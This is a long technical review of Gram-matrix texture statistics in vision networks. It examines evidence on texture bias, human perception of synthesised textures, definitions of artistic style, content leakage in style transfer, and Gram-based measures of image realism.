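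A BagNet using patches of 17 × 17 pixels had the correct label among its top five predictions for 80.5 percent of ImageNet images, about the same as AlexNet. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, it reached 87.6 percent. Some of the evidence it used was incidental, such as the fingers against a greenish background that helped it recognise the tench, a large fish that anglers often hold up for photographs.

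ImageNet labels are therefore largely predictable from small patches, but this doesn't show how an ordinary network reaches its decision. To compare ordinary networks with BagNets, Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 patches of 8 × 8 pixels that mattered most to the 33-pixel BagNet, about an eighth of the image. The average probability of the leading class was then 0.19 in VGG-16 but 0.39 in ResNet-152, a much deeper network. They also masked several separate regions, individually and together. In VGG-16, the effect of masking them together was close to the sum of the individual effects if the regions were more than about 30 pixels apart, while deeper networks departed further from this sum. VGG-16 thus behaves more like a bag-of-features model than the deeper networks do.

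Brendel and Bethge then gave VGG-16 photographs they had turned into textures by Gram matching. Its accuracy was 90.1 percent on the originals and 79.4 percent on the textures, although the textures no longer preserved the objects' overall shape. They say people find these images much harder to recognise, but give no figure for human accuracy.

The comparison with people is uneven because the textures preserve statistics that a VGG network computes, and human vision may depend on others. The textures can also preserve large parts of an object. A pool4 receptive field is 124 pixels wide, more than half the width of a standard 224-pixel input, so matching that layer may preserve a whole face or wheel. High accuracy on these textures shows that VGG-16 tolerates changes in large-scale layout, but not that it ignores shape.

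### What does the network's own decision use?

These experiments support three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- **Gram matrices are enough to synthesise a look.** The successful textures show this, for many images and some networks.
- **Gram matrices are enough to decode a label.** The classifier on pool5 shows this for VGG-19.
- **The network's own decision uses nothing else.** This requires the network to give the same output for any two images with the same Gram matrices.

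Successful synthesis or decoding from Gram statistics doesn't establish that the network uses those statistics to make its decision. In synthesis, an optimiser outside the network uses them, and in decoding, a newly trained classifier does. A layer can contain information that has no effect on the network's later computation.

The texturised photographs are a more direct test, and the result is mixed. VGG-16 usually kept the correct label, but its accuracy fell by 10.7 percentage points. Either its classification depends on something besides the matched statistics, or the optimiser didn't match them closely enough. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, because the network's output can change considerably without changing whether the label is correct.

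The claim also has to specify a layer. ResNet-50 averages each channel of its last convolutional layer over all positions, and its final classifier receives only these averages, so its decision depends only on stationary statistics of that layer. But the receptive fields there cover the whole image, so the averages can still contain information about overall shape. To show that a network uses only local texture, we would have to show that its decision depends only on the statistics of layers with small receptive fields.

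Another approach is to remove one kind of information from an image and see how much accuracy falls. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, did this with 800 photographs in 16 categories. They cut the photographs into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, or smoothed away fine detail with a filter that mostly preserves edges. Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy on the original photographs:

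| | 75-pixel pieces shuffled | 37-pixel pieces shuffled | Fine detail smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images and captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. However, their manipulations were not equally strong. In a separate check on ImageNet images, the smoothing filter left about 52 percent of the measured texture, while shuffling pieces of this smaller size left only 18 percent of the measured shape. They acknowledge that shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. The larger drop therefore doesn't prove that shape matters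 more to the network than texture.

Burgert and colleagues use "texture" more narrowly than Brendel and Bethge do, to mean fine repetitive detail, so the two groups' conclusions conflict less than they appear to. The Gram matrices of deep layers also capture how edges and parts fit together within a receptive field, which Burgert and colleagues would call local shape. Both sets of results are consistent with a network that depends on the arrangement within small regions but can tolerate large changes in where those regions are.

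The same ambiguity affects the best-known evidence for a texture bias, published by Geirhos and colleagues in 2019. They used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. Networks tended to classify these images by texture, while people classified them by shape. Burgert and colleagues object that the transferred "texture" also included colours and pieces of contour, and covered the background as well as the object. People also chose from icons that showed the objects' outlines, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

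### Information that the classifier leaves unused

A network whose classifications depend mostly on texture may still represent shape in its layers, as De Paolis and colleagues point out, citing later work by Hermann and colleagues and by Islam and colleagues. On this view, the convolutional layers contain both kinds of information, and the texture bias arises mainly in the final classifier, which learns during ordinary training to give texture more weight. This would explain how Gram matching can succeed on the same features that a content loss uses to recover the layout of a photograph.

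Like the pool5 classifier, a new classifier that extracts shape from a layer shows that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. Burgert and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-50 and found that, with the smaller pieces shuffled, modern training more than doubled the share of accuracy that the network kept. Architecture alone therefore doesn't determine how much local arrangement matters. But training changes all the weights, so the experiment can't show whether the difference lies in the final classifier or in earlier layers.

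The training data also matter. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 from scratch on satellite and aerial images, smoothing away fine detail reduced its accuracy much more than it did for ordinary photographs. Many categories in the satellite and aerial images, such as fields and residential areas, differ mainly in their surface patterns. Removing colour had a large effect for most of the medical image sets they tried. A network's preference for texture may therefore partly reflect which features are useful for its task.

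### Scrambled objects in the visual cortex

The human brain also seems to separate representation from decision. *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (Jagadeesh and Gardner, 2022) compared photographs of objects with synthesised images that contained similar features in scrambled arrangements. People are very sensitive to such changes when they look at objects. But activity in the regions of visual cortex that respond selectively to categories such as faces distinguished one category from another, but not natural images from scrambled ones. This is surprising because many researchers believe that these regions underlie object perception. Networks trained on ImageNet were similarly insensitive to the arrangement.

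If people can see a difference that these regions don't reveal, the brain must either get the information elsewhere or extract it at later stages from activity patterns in which it is hard to detect. A visual system can therefore be sensitive to arrangement even if one part of it isn't. The same is true of a network, although an ordinary classifier has far less processing after its last convolutional layer to recover what the features don't make explicit.

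Recordings from monkeys show a similar texture bias. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes recordings from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object processing, made as the researchers varied an object's shape, texture and pose independently. The responses contained information about both shape and texture, but texture was easier to decode. A matching task based on these responses grouped images by texture more consistently than by shape, and this bias was about as strong as in the networks. The researchers suggest that later stages may do the further processing needed to perceive shape.

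Other evidence suggests a gradual change along the visual pathway. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy* describes experiments in which neurons' responses guided two image generators, one that tended to produce textures and another that tended to produce whole objects. The advantage shifted towards the object generator at later stages of the pathway. The generators also differed in architecture and training, so it isn't clear which of these differences caused the shift. Even so, the shift is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole pathway represents objects only as textures.

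## Do people see Gram-matched images as the same texture?

Gatys and colleagues called their best textures almost indistinguishable from the originals, but they judged this themselves. Researchers can test with observers whether people can tell a synthesized image from its source once the Gram matrices match, or whether the distance between two Gram matrices reflects how people group textures. A good result on one test doesn't guarantee a good result on the other. For example, two shirts that people call striped may have very different Gram matrices, yet a synthetic version of either could still look exactly right.

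### Picking the odd texture out of three

In *A parametric texture model based on deep convolutional features*, Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2017) tested whether people can tell synthetic textures from their sources. They used 12 greyscale photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, including gravel, grass, crumpled paper and roof tiles. They synthesised ten images from each photograph by matching Gram matrices at the first convolutional layer of each of the five VGG-19 blocks, and ten more with Portilla and Simoncelli's model. They also made versions that matched only the first one, two, three or four of these layers.

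Each trial showed three patches around a central point. Two came from separate parts of one image, either the photograph or a synthetic version, and the third came from the other image. All three patches differed in their pixels, and observers had to pick the one "generated by a different process". The odd patch was synthetic in half the trials and photographic in the other half, so always choosing the least natural patch would not work. Guessing gives the right answer a third of the time.

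In one condition, observers looked at the central point while the patches appeared slightly to the side for 200 milliseconds. In the other, they had two seconds and could look at each patch directly. Two of the researchers completed 3,600 trials each, and ten people who were new to the images completed 720 each.

Earlier experiments by Balas with Portilla and Simoncelli's model, cited by Wallis and colleagues, gave reason to expect a difference between the conditions. When the images appeared briefly in peripheral vision, people found the odd one only about 40 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. With unlimited time and four images to choose from, they found it 85 to 90 percent of the time.

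### Which textures people could still tell apart

In the brief condition, observers could not distinguish the Gram-matched images from the photographs for 10 of the 12 textures. The count was 11 for Portilla and Simoncelli's model, although it matches only about 1,000 numbers and the Gram model matches 306,000. When observers had two seconds to look, they could not distinguish the synthesized images from the photographs for nine textures with the Gram model, but for only four with Portilla and Simoncelli's. The Gram model's advantage is therefore in details that people see only when they look directly at a texture.

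Wallis and colleagues then repeated the experiment with five observers and added Liu and colleagues' constraint on the power spectrum to the Gram loss. The table shows which textures passed under the two-second condition:

| Textures | Portilla and Simoncelli | Gram matrices | Gram matrices and spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet, cracks, gravel, paper | passed | passed | passed |
| Beans, bricks, flowers, grass, scrap | failed | passed | passed, some slightly less well |
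| Metal floor, roof tiles | failed | failed | passed for most observers |
| Candy | failed | failed | failed |

The metal floor and the roof tiles repeat regularly across the whole image, a kind of structure that Gram matrices often lose. The spectrum constraint made the synthesized versions of both much harder to distinguish from the photographs, although one of the researchers could still pick out the metal floor with high accuracy. For the roof tiles, Portilla and Simoncelli's model was closer to the photograph than the Gram model, perhaps because it correlates filter outputs at neighbouring positions.

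The candy photograph shows large, glossy sweets that overlap and shade each other. The Gram model reproduced the gloss but not the structure of the sweets. Wallis and colleagues suspected that the sweets were too large for the filters at some important layer, but rescaling the image didn't seem to help.

The optimiser never matched the candy image's Gram statistics exactly, so the image does not strictly prove that those statistics are incomplete. Incomplete matching may also explain why adding the fifth layer made many textures slightly easier to distinguish. Matching more statistics exactly can only bring an image closer to its source, but the optimiser stopped at a higher loss with five layers than with four. Running it for longer would probably not fix the candy image, since in Wallis and colleagues' experience the coarse structure settles within about 200 of the 1,000 iterations.

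Passing also doesn't prove that the images look identical. In the first experiment, each combination of texture, model and viewing time had only 100 trials across all observers, so the experiment could easily fail to detect a true accuracy of 40 percent. Wallis and colleagues also point out that some of the photographs are uneven. The flowers, for example, get smaller towards one side, so two patches of the same photograph can differ visibly and mislead the observer.

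### Could the model have copied the photographs?

The five-layer model matches nearly five times as many numbers as a greyscale image has pixels, so it might reproduce the photograph. The odd-one-out task would not detect such copying, because the patches in a trial never show the same part of the image. A model that only shifted the photograph sideways would pass easily.

Wallis and colleagues cut patches 32, 64 and 128 pixels wide from the synthetic images and searched the photograph for the most similar patch of the same size. The best matches were no closer than those between different parts of the photograph itself, so the Gram model had not copied patches of these sizes. The metal floor and roof tiles were the most repetitive textures, so any convincing synthesis of them has to repeat parts almost exactly.

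### The same kind of texture or the same image?

Vision researchers call two physically different images metamers if people cannot tell them apart. Wallis and colleagues' study did not test whether Gram matching produces metamers, although *Beyond Bouma's window* (2019) cites it for the claim that Gram matching often creates "true metamers". Observers in the study could probably see that the three patches they were shown were all different, but they could not tell which one came from a different source. Wallis and colleagues call this categorical losslessness, meaning that the synthetic image passes as another sample of the same texture. This is the appropriate standard for a texture model, which is supposed to produce a new arrangement, such as a gravel path with the stones in different places.

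The stricter standard matters for theories of peripheral vision. According to one theory, the visual system keeps only texture-like statistics away from the centre of gaze, averaged over regions that grow with distance from it. If so, an image that matches the statistics in every region should be a metamer of the original. Freeman and Simoncelli reported in 2011 that people could not distinguish two such synthetic images when the regions were about half as wide as their distance from the centre. But both images could differ from the original photograph in the same way, so this result doesn't show that either of them looks like it.

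Wallis, Funke and colleagues made the missing comparison in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers* (2019). Funke (2023), in *Visual Processing and Latent Representations in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, summarises the main experiment, which used 20 photographs, about half showing mostly texture and half showing scenes. When people compared the synthetic images with the originals, they detected differences even when the regions were less than half as wide as their distance from the centre. For two of the scenes, they were almost always right when the regions were only a quarter as wide as that distance.

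These images were made with statistics like Portilla and Simoncelli's, so better features might have solved the problem. A second model therefore used VGG-19's texture features, but people again found it easier to tell scenes from their originals than textures from theirs.

In another experiment, Funke and colleagues used the VGG-19 texture model to change only small patches of a photograph. People noticed even small changes in parts of the image with scene-like structure, but could miss large changes in areas of texture. The success of Gram matching in the 2017 experiment therefore applies to pictures that people already see as texture, not to arbitrary parts of a photograph.

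*Beyond Bouma's window* gives another example of this limit. It applies Gatys and colleagues' method to patterns used to test crowding, the difficulty of recognising something in peripheral vision when other objects surround it. Observers have to detect a small sideways offset between two lines in these patterns. The offset was hard to see in the synthesised versions, and enlarging or shrinking the patterns didn't change this.

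### Images between two textures

Asking people to tell Gram-matched images from their sources only tests pairs whose Gram matrices are nearly identical. To find out whether larger distances between Gram matrices correspond to larger visible differences, we need images that lie between two textures. Averaging the pixels of the two textures doesn't produce such images, because it gives a "double exposure" with both patterns visible at once, as Zhao and Simoncelli show.

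The alternative is to average the statistics and synthesise an image that matches the result. But the halfway point depends on how we describe the textures. Zhao and Simoncelli's model can describe a texture by the average values of its statistics or by a set of parameters that determine those averages. They note that a straight line in one description is usually a curve in the other, so the two descriptions give different intermediate images.

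Another problem with averaging two textures' Gram matrices is that a patchwork of the textures matches the average as well as a true blend does. If we put half of one texture next to half of the other, the Gram matrix of the combined image, divided by the number of positions, is almost exactly the average of the two textures' matrices.

Vacher, Davila and colleagues (2020), in *Texture Interpolation for Probing Visual Perception*, instead move the means and covariances of the features along the path given by optimal transport. Suppose a channel has mean zero in both textures and a standard deviation of 1 in one and 3 in the other. Halfway between them, averaging the second moments gives 5, or a standard deviation of 2.24, while the transport path gives a standard deviation of 2. They used images along this path to measure how human observers' perception of the texture changes and how sensitive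 neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys are to the change. Unlike the odd-one-out results, this kind of experiment can show whether equal steps in the statistics look equal.

### Do Gram distances group textures as people do?

de Paolis and colleagues compared Gram distances with the words people use for textures. They used 5,640 photographs in 47 classes of 120 images each, with labels such as "blotchy", "striped", "bumpy" and "woven". The labels come from a study of the adjectives that people use for textures, and human annotators assigned them to the images.

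They computed the Gram matrices of every photograph at five layers of each of 12 networks trained to recognise objects. They then grouped the photographs separately for each layer, without using the labels. The clustering algorithm starts with every photograph in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the squared distances within groups, until 47 groups are left.

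To compare these groups with the human classes, they used mutual information, which measures how much knowing an image's group reduces the uncertainty about its class:

MI = H(class) − H(class | group)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With 47 equally common classes, H(class) is log₂ 47, or about 5.5 bits. The mutual information would equal H(class) if the groups reproduced the classes perfectly, and zero if the groups were unrelated to the classes.

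For most of the networks, mutual information rose with depth and was highest at the last of the five layers. The best result was only about 2.7 bits. At that level, knowing an image's group leaves as much uncertainty about its class as choosing among seven equally likely candidates, out of 47 classes in total. The groups match the human classes much better than chance but don't come close to reproducing them, and de Paolis and colleagues conclude that the Gram representation is "far from perfect".

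### Why information can be missing from the groups

The clustering may miss information that the Gram matrices contain, because it treats every entry as equally important. For example, it can group images by contrast instead of pattern. Suppose one channel detects stripes and another detects dots, and a photograph of bold stripes has average squared responses of (100, 0). Halving the contrast roughly halves the responses, which reduces their squares to about a quarter, so faint stripes give (25, 0) and equally faint dots give (0, 25). The distance between the bold and faint stripes is 75, but the distance between the faint stripes and faint dots is only about 35. The algorithm would group the faint patterns together, even though stripes and dots activate different channels.

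The 2.7 bits figure applies to Gram matrices compared by plain distance. The matrices may contain considerably more information about the classes, since a trained classifier could learn to ignore contrast. Gatys and colleagues' trained classifier recognised objects from Gram matrices almost as well as VGG-19 itself.

Sharing a label is also different from looking alike. *Deep Filter Banks for Texture Recognition, Description, and Segmentation* (Cimpoi, Maji and colleagues, 2016) describes the dataset as part of a vocabulary of texture attributes rather than of particular textures or materials. A zebra and a deckchair can both be "striped" and still look different. Some photographs also fit several labels, and people grouping the photographs without labels would probably not reproduce all 47 classes either. Without a measurement of how well people agree with the labels on this task, we don't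 know how far 2.7 bits is below human performance.

The modest clustering result is therefore compatible with the success of Gram matching in Wallis and colleagues' experiment. Matching a Gram matrix almost exactly can reproduce a particular striped fabric, even if Gram distances don't place that fabric near other striped things. Reproducing the fabric is enough for a texture model, but a measure of texture similarity must also place similar textures near each other.

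### Are more brain-like networks better at texture?

de Paolis and colleagues also asked whether networks that are better models of the visual system have more human-like Gram matrices. They took each network's highest mutual information and correlated it with Brain-Score, a set of tests that compare networks with the brain and with behaviour in object recognition. The tests cover recordings from four areas of the macaque visual system, from the early area V1 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

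| Part of Brain-Score | Correlation with mutual information | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| V2 | −0.262 | 0.41 |
| V1 | −0.229 | 0.47 |
| All neural tests | −0.165 | 0.60 |
| Overall average | −0.130 | 0.68 |
| IT | −0.104 | 0.74 |
| V4 | −0.063 | 0.84 |
| Behaviour | −0.029 | 0.92 |

None of the correlations is significant, but with only 12 networks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 in absolute value to be significant at the 5 percent level. A real correlation of 0.5 would usually go undetected. For the overall average, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.65 to 0.48, which includes fairly strong correlations in either direction.

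The sample also has limited variety, since ten of the 12 networks come from three families: five ResNets, three DenseNets and two VGG networks. De Paolis and colleagues report overall neural scores of 0.081 for ResNet-101 and 0.044 for ResNet-152, while the other ten networks score between 0.206 and 0.344. These two low scores can strongly influence the correlations with the neural tests.

The choice of layers may matter too. The researchers aimed for similar relative depths in all the networks, but the five layers they list for Inception-v3 are all convolutions at its start, before the first branching block. Mutual information usually rises with depth, so their result for Inception-v3 probably underestimates how well it could do.

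de Paolis and colleagues conclude that texture perception involves mechanisms distinct from those that object-recognition networks usually model. The results are consistent with this, but they don't establish it. They do show that a high Brain-Score is no guarantee of human-like texture groups. ResNet-50 has the highest overall score of the 12, yet no network's groups contained more than about half of the information in the labels.

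### Comparing people with vision transformers

*Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) adds an experiment with 51 people. It used the same 5,640 photographs and three synthetic versions of each: one made by Gram matching, one with Portilla and Simoncelli's model, and one with a much simpler model. The third was a random black-and-white pattern that matched a single statistic of 2 × 2 pixel blocks.

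Participants saw three greyscale images for 200 milliseconds and chose the odd one out, as in Wallis and colleagues' brief condition. Two images were of one type, such as photographs, and the third was of another, such as Gram-matched textures. People generally distinguished the black-and-white patterns from the other types easily, but had more difficulty distinguishing between photographs, Gram-matched textures and Portilla and Simoncelli's textures.

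This agrees with the finding that both models do well in brief views, but it is weaker evidence that a synthetic texture resembles its source. The three images in a trial only had to belong to the same class, such as "braided", so two photographs could show very different braids. People almost always picked out an image of another type when it appeared with two black-and-white patterns, but were only moderately accurate at picking out one black-and-white pattern from two images of another type. The researchers attribute this difference partly to how much the two matching images differ from each other.

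They then tested whether four networks predict which types people confuse. For each photograph, they found the nearest neighbour in a network's features and checked whether the synthetic versions of the same two photographs were also close together. This measures how similarly the network represents the two types, from close to 0 when the neighbours are unrelated to close to 1 when they are preserved.

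For CLIP, the similarity was at least 0.9 among photographs, Gram-matched textures and Portilla and Simoncelli's textures. For VGG-19, it was at most about 0.1 for any pair of types. The networks' values correlated strongly with human accuracy for the transformers CLIP (0.96), DINO-v2 (0.96) and iGPT (0.94). For VGG-19, the correlation was 0.66, which was not significant (p = 0.15). The researchers conclude that transformers may capture human texture perception more faithfully than convolutional networks.

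However, each correlation is calculated from only six points, because four types of texture give six pairs. The 95 percent confidence interval for VGG-19 runs from about −0.33 to 0.96, which includes the transformers' values. Three of the six pairs involve the black-and-white patterns, so a network can score well mainly by separating these from everything else. The comparison includes only one convolutional network, so it cannot show that architecture is the cause of the difference.

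The low similarity for VGG-19 is surprising, because the Gram-matched images have nearly the same Gram matrices as the photographs in this network. It may partly reflect the experiment's method, which compared features rather than Gram matrices. The researchers averaged the transformers' features over all positions, but describe no such step for VGG-19. If they compared VGG-19's feature maps position by position, the distances would depend on each image's layout, which Gram matching changes by design. The neighbours could then differ even if the textures looked the same. Repeating the analysis with VGG-19's channel means or Gram matrices would show how much of the gap between the networks comes from this difference in method.

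## Is what these statistics capture really style?

Whether Gram matrices capture style depends partly on what "style" means. People who build style transfer methods use the word more narrowly than people who study paintings.

### Definitions of style

Li and colleagues, Huang and Gupta, and Kalischek and colleagues treat style as the distribution of a network's features over one image. Huang and Gupta describe this informally as a distribution of colours, roughness, smoothness and sharp edges, and accept that this distribution ignores position. For them, content is what the image shows, such as a dog on a porch, and style is its textural information.

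Others regard texture and colour as only part of style. Lokesh, Singh and colleagues (2026) say in *StyleJudge* that Gram matrices capture global texture but miss cues from composition. *Unified Style Transfer* (2021) tests whether distances between channel statistics match the historical relations among movements such as Realism and Impressionism, but acknowledges that people classify paintings by more than such low-level properties.

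Wright and Ommer (2022) note in *ArtFID* that art historians have long disagreed about how to define style. They adopt a common definition from the art historian Eric Fernie, who calls style a "distinctive manner which permits the grouping of works into related categories". By this definition, composition, distortion of form and choice of subject can all belong to a style if they help to group works. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) similarly define style as the global characteristics that people identify with an artist or movement, including colour, brushwork, composition and perspective.

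Even a benchmark for style transfer can need this broader sense of style. In *Perceptually Aligned Evaluation of Style Transfer*, Deng, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) made subject matter one of three criteria for choosing style images. They reasoned that genres such as portraiture and landscape are based on subject, and that some motifs occur only with particular subjects.

### *The Starry Night* without positions

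Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* is about 92 cm wide, so in a copy 512 pixels wide, each pixel covers 1.8 mm of canvas. A conv1_1 response depends on a patch about half a centimetre wide, enough to register the colours and the edges of strokes. A conv3_1 response depends on a patch about 4 cm wide and can register several parallel strokes and how they curve. In conv5_1 the receptive field is 28 cm wide, nearly a third of the canvas's width, and can contain a whole star with the rings of light around it.

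Position-free statistics of these layers can therefore capture the palette, the brushwork, many of the swirls, and proportions such as how much of the canvas is sky. But they don't record that the sky is above the village, the cypress is on the left, or the moon is at the top right. An image with the moon at the bottom left and pieces of the village among the stars could have nearly the same statistics, with differences coming only from where the pieces meet.

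Gram matrices reflect only part of how a painter distorts form. Van Gogh painted the hills like waves and the cypress like a flame, and the features capture these bent contours where they fit inside a receptive field. In style transfer, however, the content loss keeps the photograph's contours near their original positions, so a photographed church can take on van Gogh's strokes and still have a straight spire.

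Subject matter poses the opposite problem. The statistics cannot capture van Gogh's decision to paint a village at night, but the deep layers respond to stars and spires. Closely matching the statistics of those layers can add them to a photograph that had none, as Huang and Gupta found with their critics.

### Finding paintings by the same artist

If style is what identifies an artist, a good measure of style should place paintings by the same artist close together. Somepalli and colleagues tested this on WikiArt, a collection of 80,096 artworks by 1,119 artists. They used 16,006 of the works as queries and searched for the nearest neighbours of each among the rest. The table compares the Gram matrix of the last VGG layer with two general-purpose networks and with CSD, an embedding that they trained for style:

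| Features | Nearest work is by the same artist | At least one of the ten nearest is |
|---|---|---|
| VGG Gram matrix | 25.9% | 52.7% |
| DINO | 44.0% | 69.4% |
| CLIP, large version | 59.4% | 82.9% |
| CSD, large version | 64.6% | 85.7% |

Random guessing would pick the right artist about 0.09 percent of the time, so the Gram matrix contains a lot of information about who painted a picture, but it still does much worse than the other features. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because this test used only the last of the five layers used in style transfer, leaving out the shallow ones that register colour and fine brushwork. CLIP also has an advantage because it learned from captions on the web, many of which presumably name the artist.

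Artists also tend to repeat their subjects, so a network can find the right artist by recognising water lilies or ballet dancers. Somepalli and colleagues provide some evidence of this. They generated images with Stable Diffusion from prompts that named an artist, then used CSD to search a captioned collection for images by that artist. When the prompt left the subject open, the nearest match was by the named artist 24.5 percent of the time. For prompts that specified a woman, a house or a dog, the figures were 10.8, 6.4 and 4.9 percent. The generator may imitate artists less well on subjects they rarely painted, which could explain part of the drop.

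Untrained people also do poorly at this task. Thirty of them tried to pick, from four images, the one by the same artist as a query image, and they did worse than every feature extractor in the comparison except one, a network designed to detect copied images. A measure can therefore identify artists well without agreeing with what most people see as similar in style.

### Predicting people's judgements

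Wright and Ommer compared ArtFID, the product of a style term and a content term, with people's preferences among 13 style transfer methods. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk cast 31,200 votes on pairs of images. ArtFID's ranking of the methods correlated at 0.934 with the ranking from the votes.

The style term compares means and covariances, but not of the same distribution as in Li and colleagues' argument. Each sample is the feature vector of a whole image, and the term compares a set of paintings with a set of stylised images. Wright and Ommer trained their network to recognise the artist and period of about 241,000 artworks. When they used the same architecture trained on ImageNet, the correlation fell to 0.302, which is not significant with 13 methods. Means and covariances can therefore agree with human preferences, but here they did so only after the network had learned to distinguish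 artists and periods.

Deng and colleagues asked people to judge style and content separately. They applied 12 methods to every combination of 12 style images and six photographs, which gave 864 images. In 34,608 comparisons, 264 participants chose which of two images captured the style better, which preserved the content better, and which was the better combination overall. In more than half of the comparisons, people chose one image for style and the other for content. In those cases, their overall choice matched their choice for style 80.3 percent of the time.

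Gatys and colleagues' method came first overall in Deng and colleagues' study, although its results varied widely between images. It was strong on style and weaker on content. It beat both the AdaIN network and a newer method, AdaAttN, whereas in Wright and Ommer's study it had ranked below both and come second to last. The two studies used different images, and Deng and colleagues deliberately included works with distinctive motifs and clear stylistic markers, which may favour a method that transfers texture strongly.

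The Gram loss was much worse at scoring images than at making them. Deng and colleagues ranked each method's 72 images by Gram loss, and the average correlation with the study's ranking by style was only 0.039. One likely reason is that the 72 images come from 12 different style images, whose Gram losses are not on the same scale. Gram entries depend strongly on contrast, so halving the contrast reduces the loss for the same relative error to about a sixteenth. As a result, a poor imitation of a pale ink landscape can score better than a good imitation of a vivid abstract painting.

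Lokesh and colleagues found a similarly weak correlation, 0.041, on 728 images in ten styles. They compared each image with another in the same style but with a different subject, so differences in subject also affected the Gram loss. The correlation was 0.291 for StyleJudge, their small vision-language model trained to rate stylised images.

The ratings in this study are less reliable than Deng and colleagues' because only one person rated each image, and all three raters belonged to the project. Most of the images were also intermediate steps between a photograph and its stylised version. Perceptual distance from the original photograph correlated with the ratings at 0.405, more strongly than any of the style measures, although it doesn't depend on the intended style.

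### Content leakage

*CLeaR* (2026) defines content leakage as the appearance of objects, layouts or meanings from the style image in the output. For example, a locomotive generated in the style of a picture of a car may come out shaped like a car.

Leakage makes style-similarity scores hard to interpret, because copying the style image raises them. An exact copy has a Gram loss of zero. *SafeStyle* (2026) describes a clear case with IP-Adapter, which feeds an embedding of the style image into a diffusion model while a text prompt specifies the subject. IP-Adapter had the highest style similarity of the methods compared, but its prompt-matching score was only 0.085, against 0.236 for SafeStyle's own method. Tests in which the style image and the prompt had unrelated subjects indicated that the high style score came from copying. *TRACE* (2026) finds the same pattern among methods that restyle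 photographs, where StyleID, AttenST and InstantStyle had higher style scores than TRACE's own method but also leaked more content.

One remedy for content leakage is to remove the content from the description of the style image. *CleanStyle* (2026) traces leakage to the minor components of style embeddings, which contain unintended details of the reference's content, and filters out those components. According to *CLeaR*, stronger suppression can weaken the style, while preserving more of the style can bring the unwanted content back. *Borrow the Style, Follow the Prompt* (2026) also says that suppressing content can remove style that should transfer. Its method first trains a pathway with the content suppressed, then adds corrections from the full features to restore the lost style.

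The right amount of suppression also differs from image to image. *Only-Style* reports that no fixed strength for the attention between the reference and the new image worked in every case, so its method marks a patch as leaking if it contains more information about the reference's subject than about the requested one, then adjusts the strength based on the marked patches.

These results are evidence that current features do not separate style cleanly from content, though a better representation might. Part of the difficulty is that it is unclear whether style includes motifs. The claw-like foam in Hokusai's *Great Wave* is part of the subject, but people also recognise the style partly by it. Such foam on a photographed lake is successful transfer if style includes motifs, and leakage otherwise. In practice, the choice of layers for the Gram matrices determines whether motifs are treated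 as style.

### Gram matrices as descriptors of realism

Gram matrices can also be useful where nobody needs to settle what artistic style is. Yao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap*, use them to measure how far computer-generated driving scenes differ from real ones. They compute the Gram matrix of a shallow ResNet-18 layer, because shallow features grouped images by dataset while deeper ones grouped them by scene. A small trained network then reduces the matrix to 64 numbers. Training pulls all real images together and pushes each synthetic dataset away from them. The score is the distance between the average of a dataset and the average of the real images:

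| Dataset | Type | Used in training | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | real | yes | 0.103 |
| Cityscapes | real | yes | 0.122 |
| nuScenes | real | no | 0.143 |
| SHIFT | synthetic | no | 0.210 |
| Virtual KITTI 2 | synthetic | yes | 0.275 |
| Virtual KITTI | synthetic | yes | 0.316 |

Yao and colleagues say that the measure agrees with human perception, but they collected no ratings. They checked it against the order they expected, such as Virtual KITTI 2 being more realistic than its predecessor. The most informative results are for nuScenes and SHIFT, which came out in the expected order even though the network had not seen them in training. The two Virtual KITTI datasets may score worst partly because training pushed them away from the real images. Yao and colleagues also removed the night scenes from nuScenes and SHIFT. They did not test the same training without Gram matrices,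 so it isn't clear how much the matrices contribute.

Napolitano and Nguyen's *Gram-MMD* (2026) did use human ratings. It converts each image's Gram matrix into a vector, then computes the MMD between the vectors from a set of real photographs and those from a set of images being evaluated. Each sample is therefore a whole image, whereas in Li and colleagues' identity each sample is a position within one image. *Gram-MMD* also uses a Gaussian kernel instead of a quadratic one.

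Napolitano and Nguyen tested Gram-MMD on 480 AI-generated images, each rated for realism by at least 23 people. They sorted the images by rating into 24 groups of 20, and the Gram-MMD distance to real photographs fell as the ratings rose. A similar measure based on CLIP features stopped tracking the ratings above about 60 out of 100. In a second test, the CLIP measure placed Virtual KITTI 2 slightly closer to real KITTI scenes than it placed real car photographs, presumably because Virtual KITTI 2 copies KITTI's street scenes. Gram-MMD placed the real photographs closer, but both of its distances were below 10⁻⁸. This suggests that the kernel hardly varied over these images, so the order is more meaningful than the size of the gap.

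These experiments support Gram matrices as a measure of realism, not of artistic style. They also give little reason to prefer VGG-19. Before the main tests, Napolitano and Nguyen compared 780 combinations of network, layer and kernel width by how steadily the distance grew as they damaged a set of photographs. Only one of the best 20 used VGG-19. Most used the encoders of image-compression networks, which must preserve fine detail to reconstruct an image.

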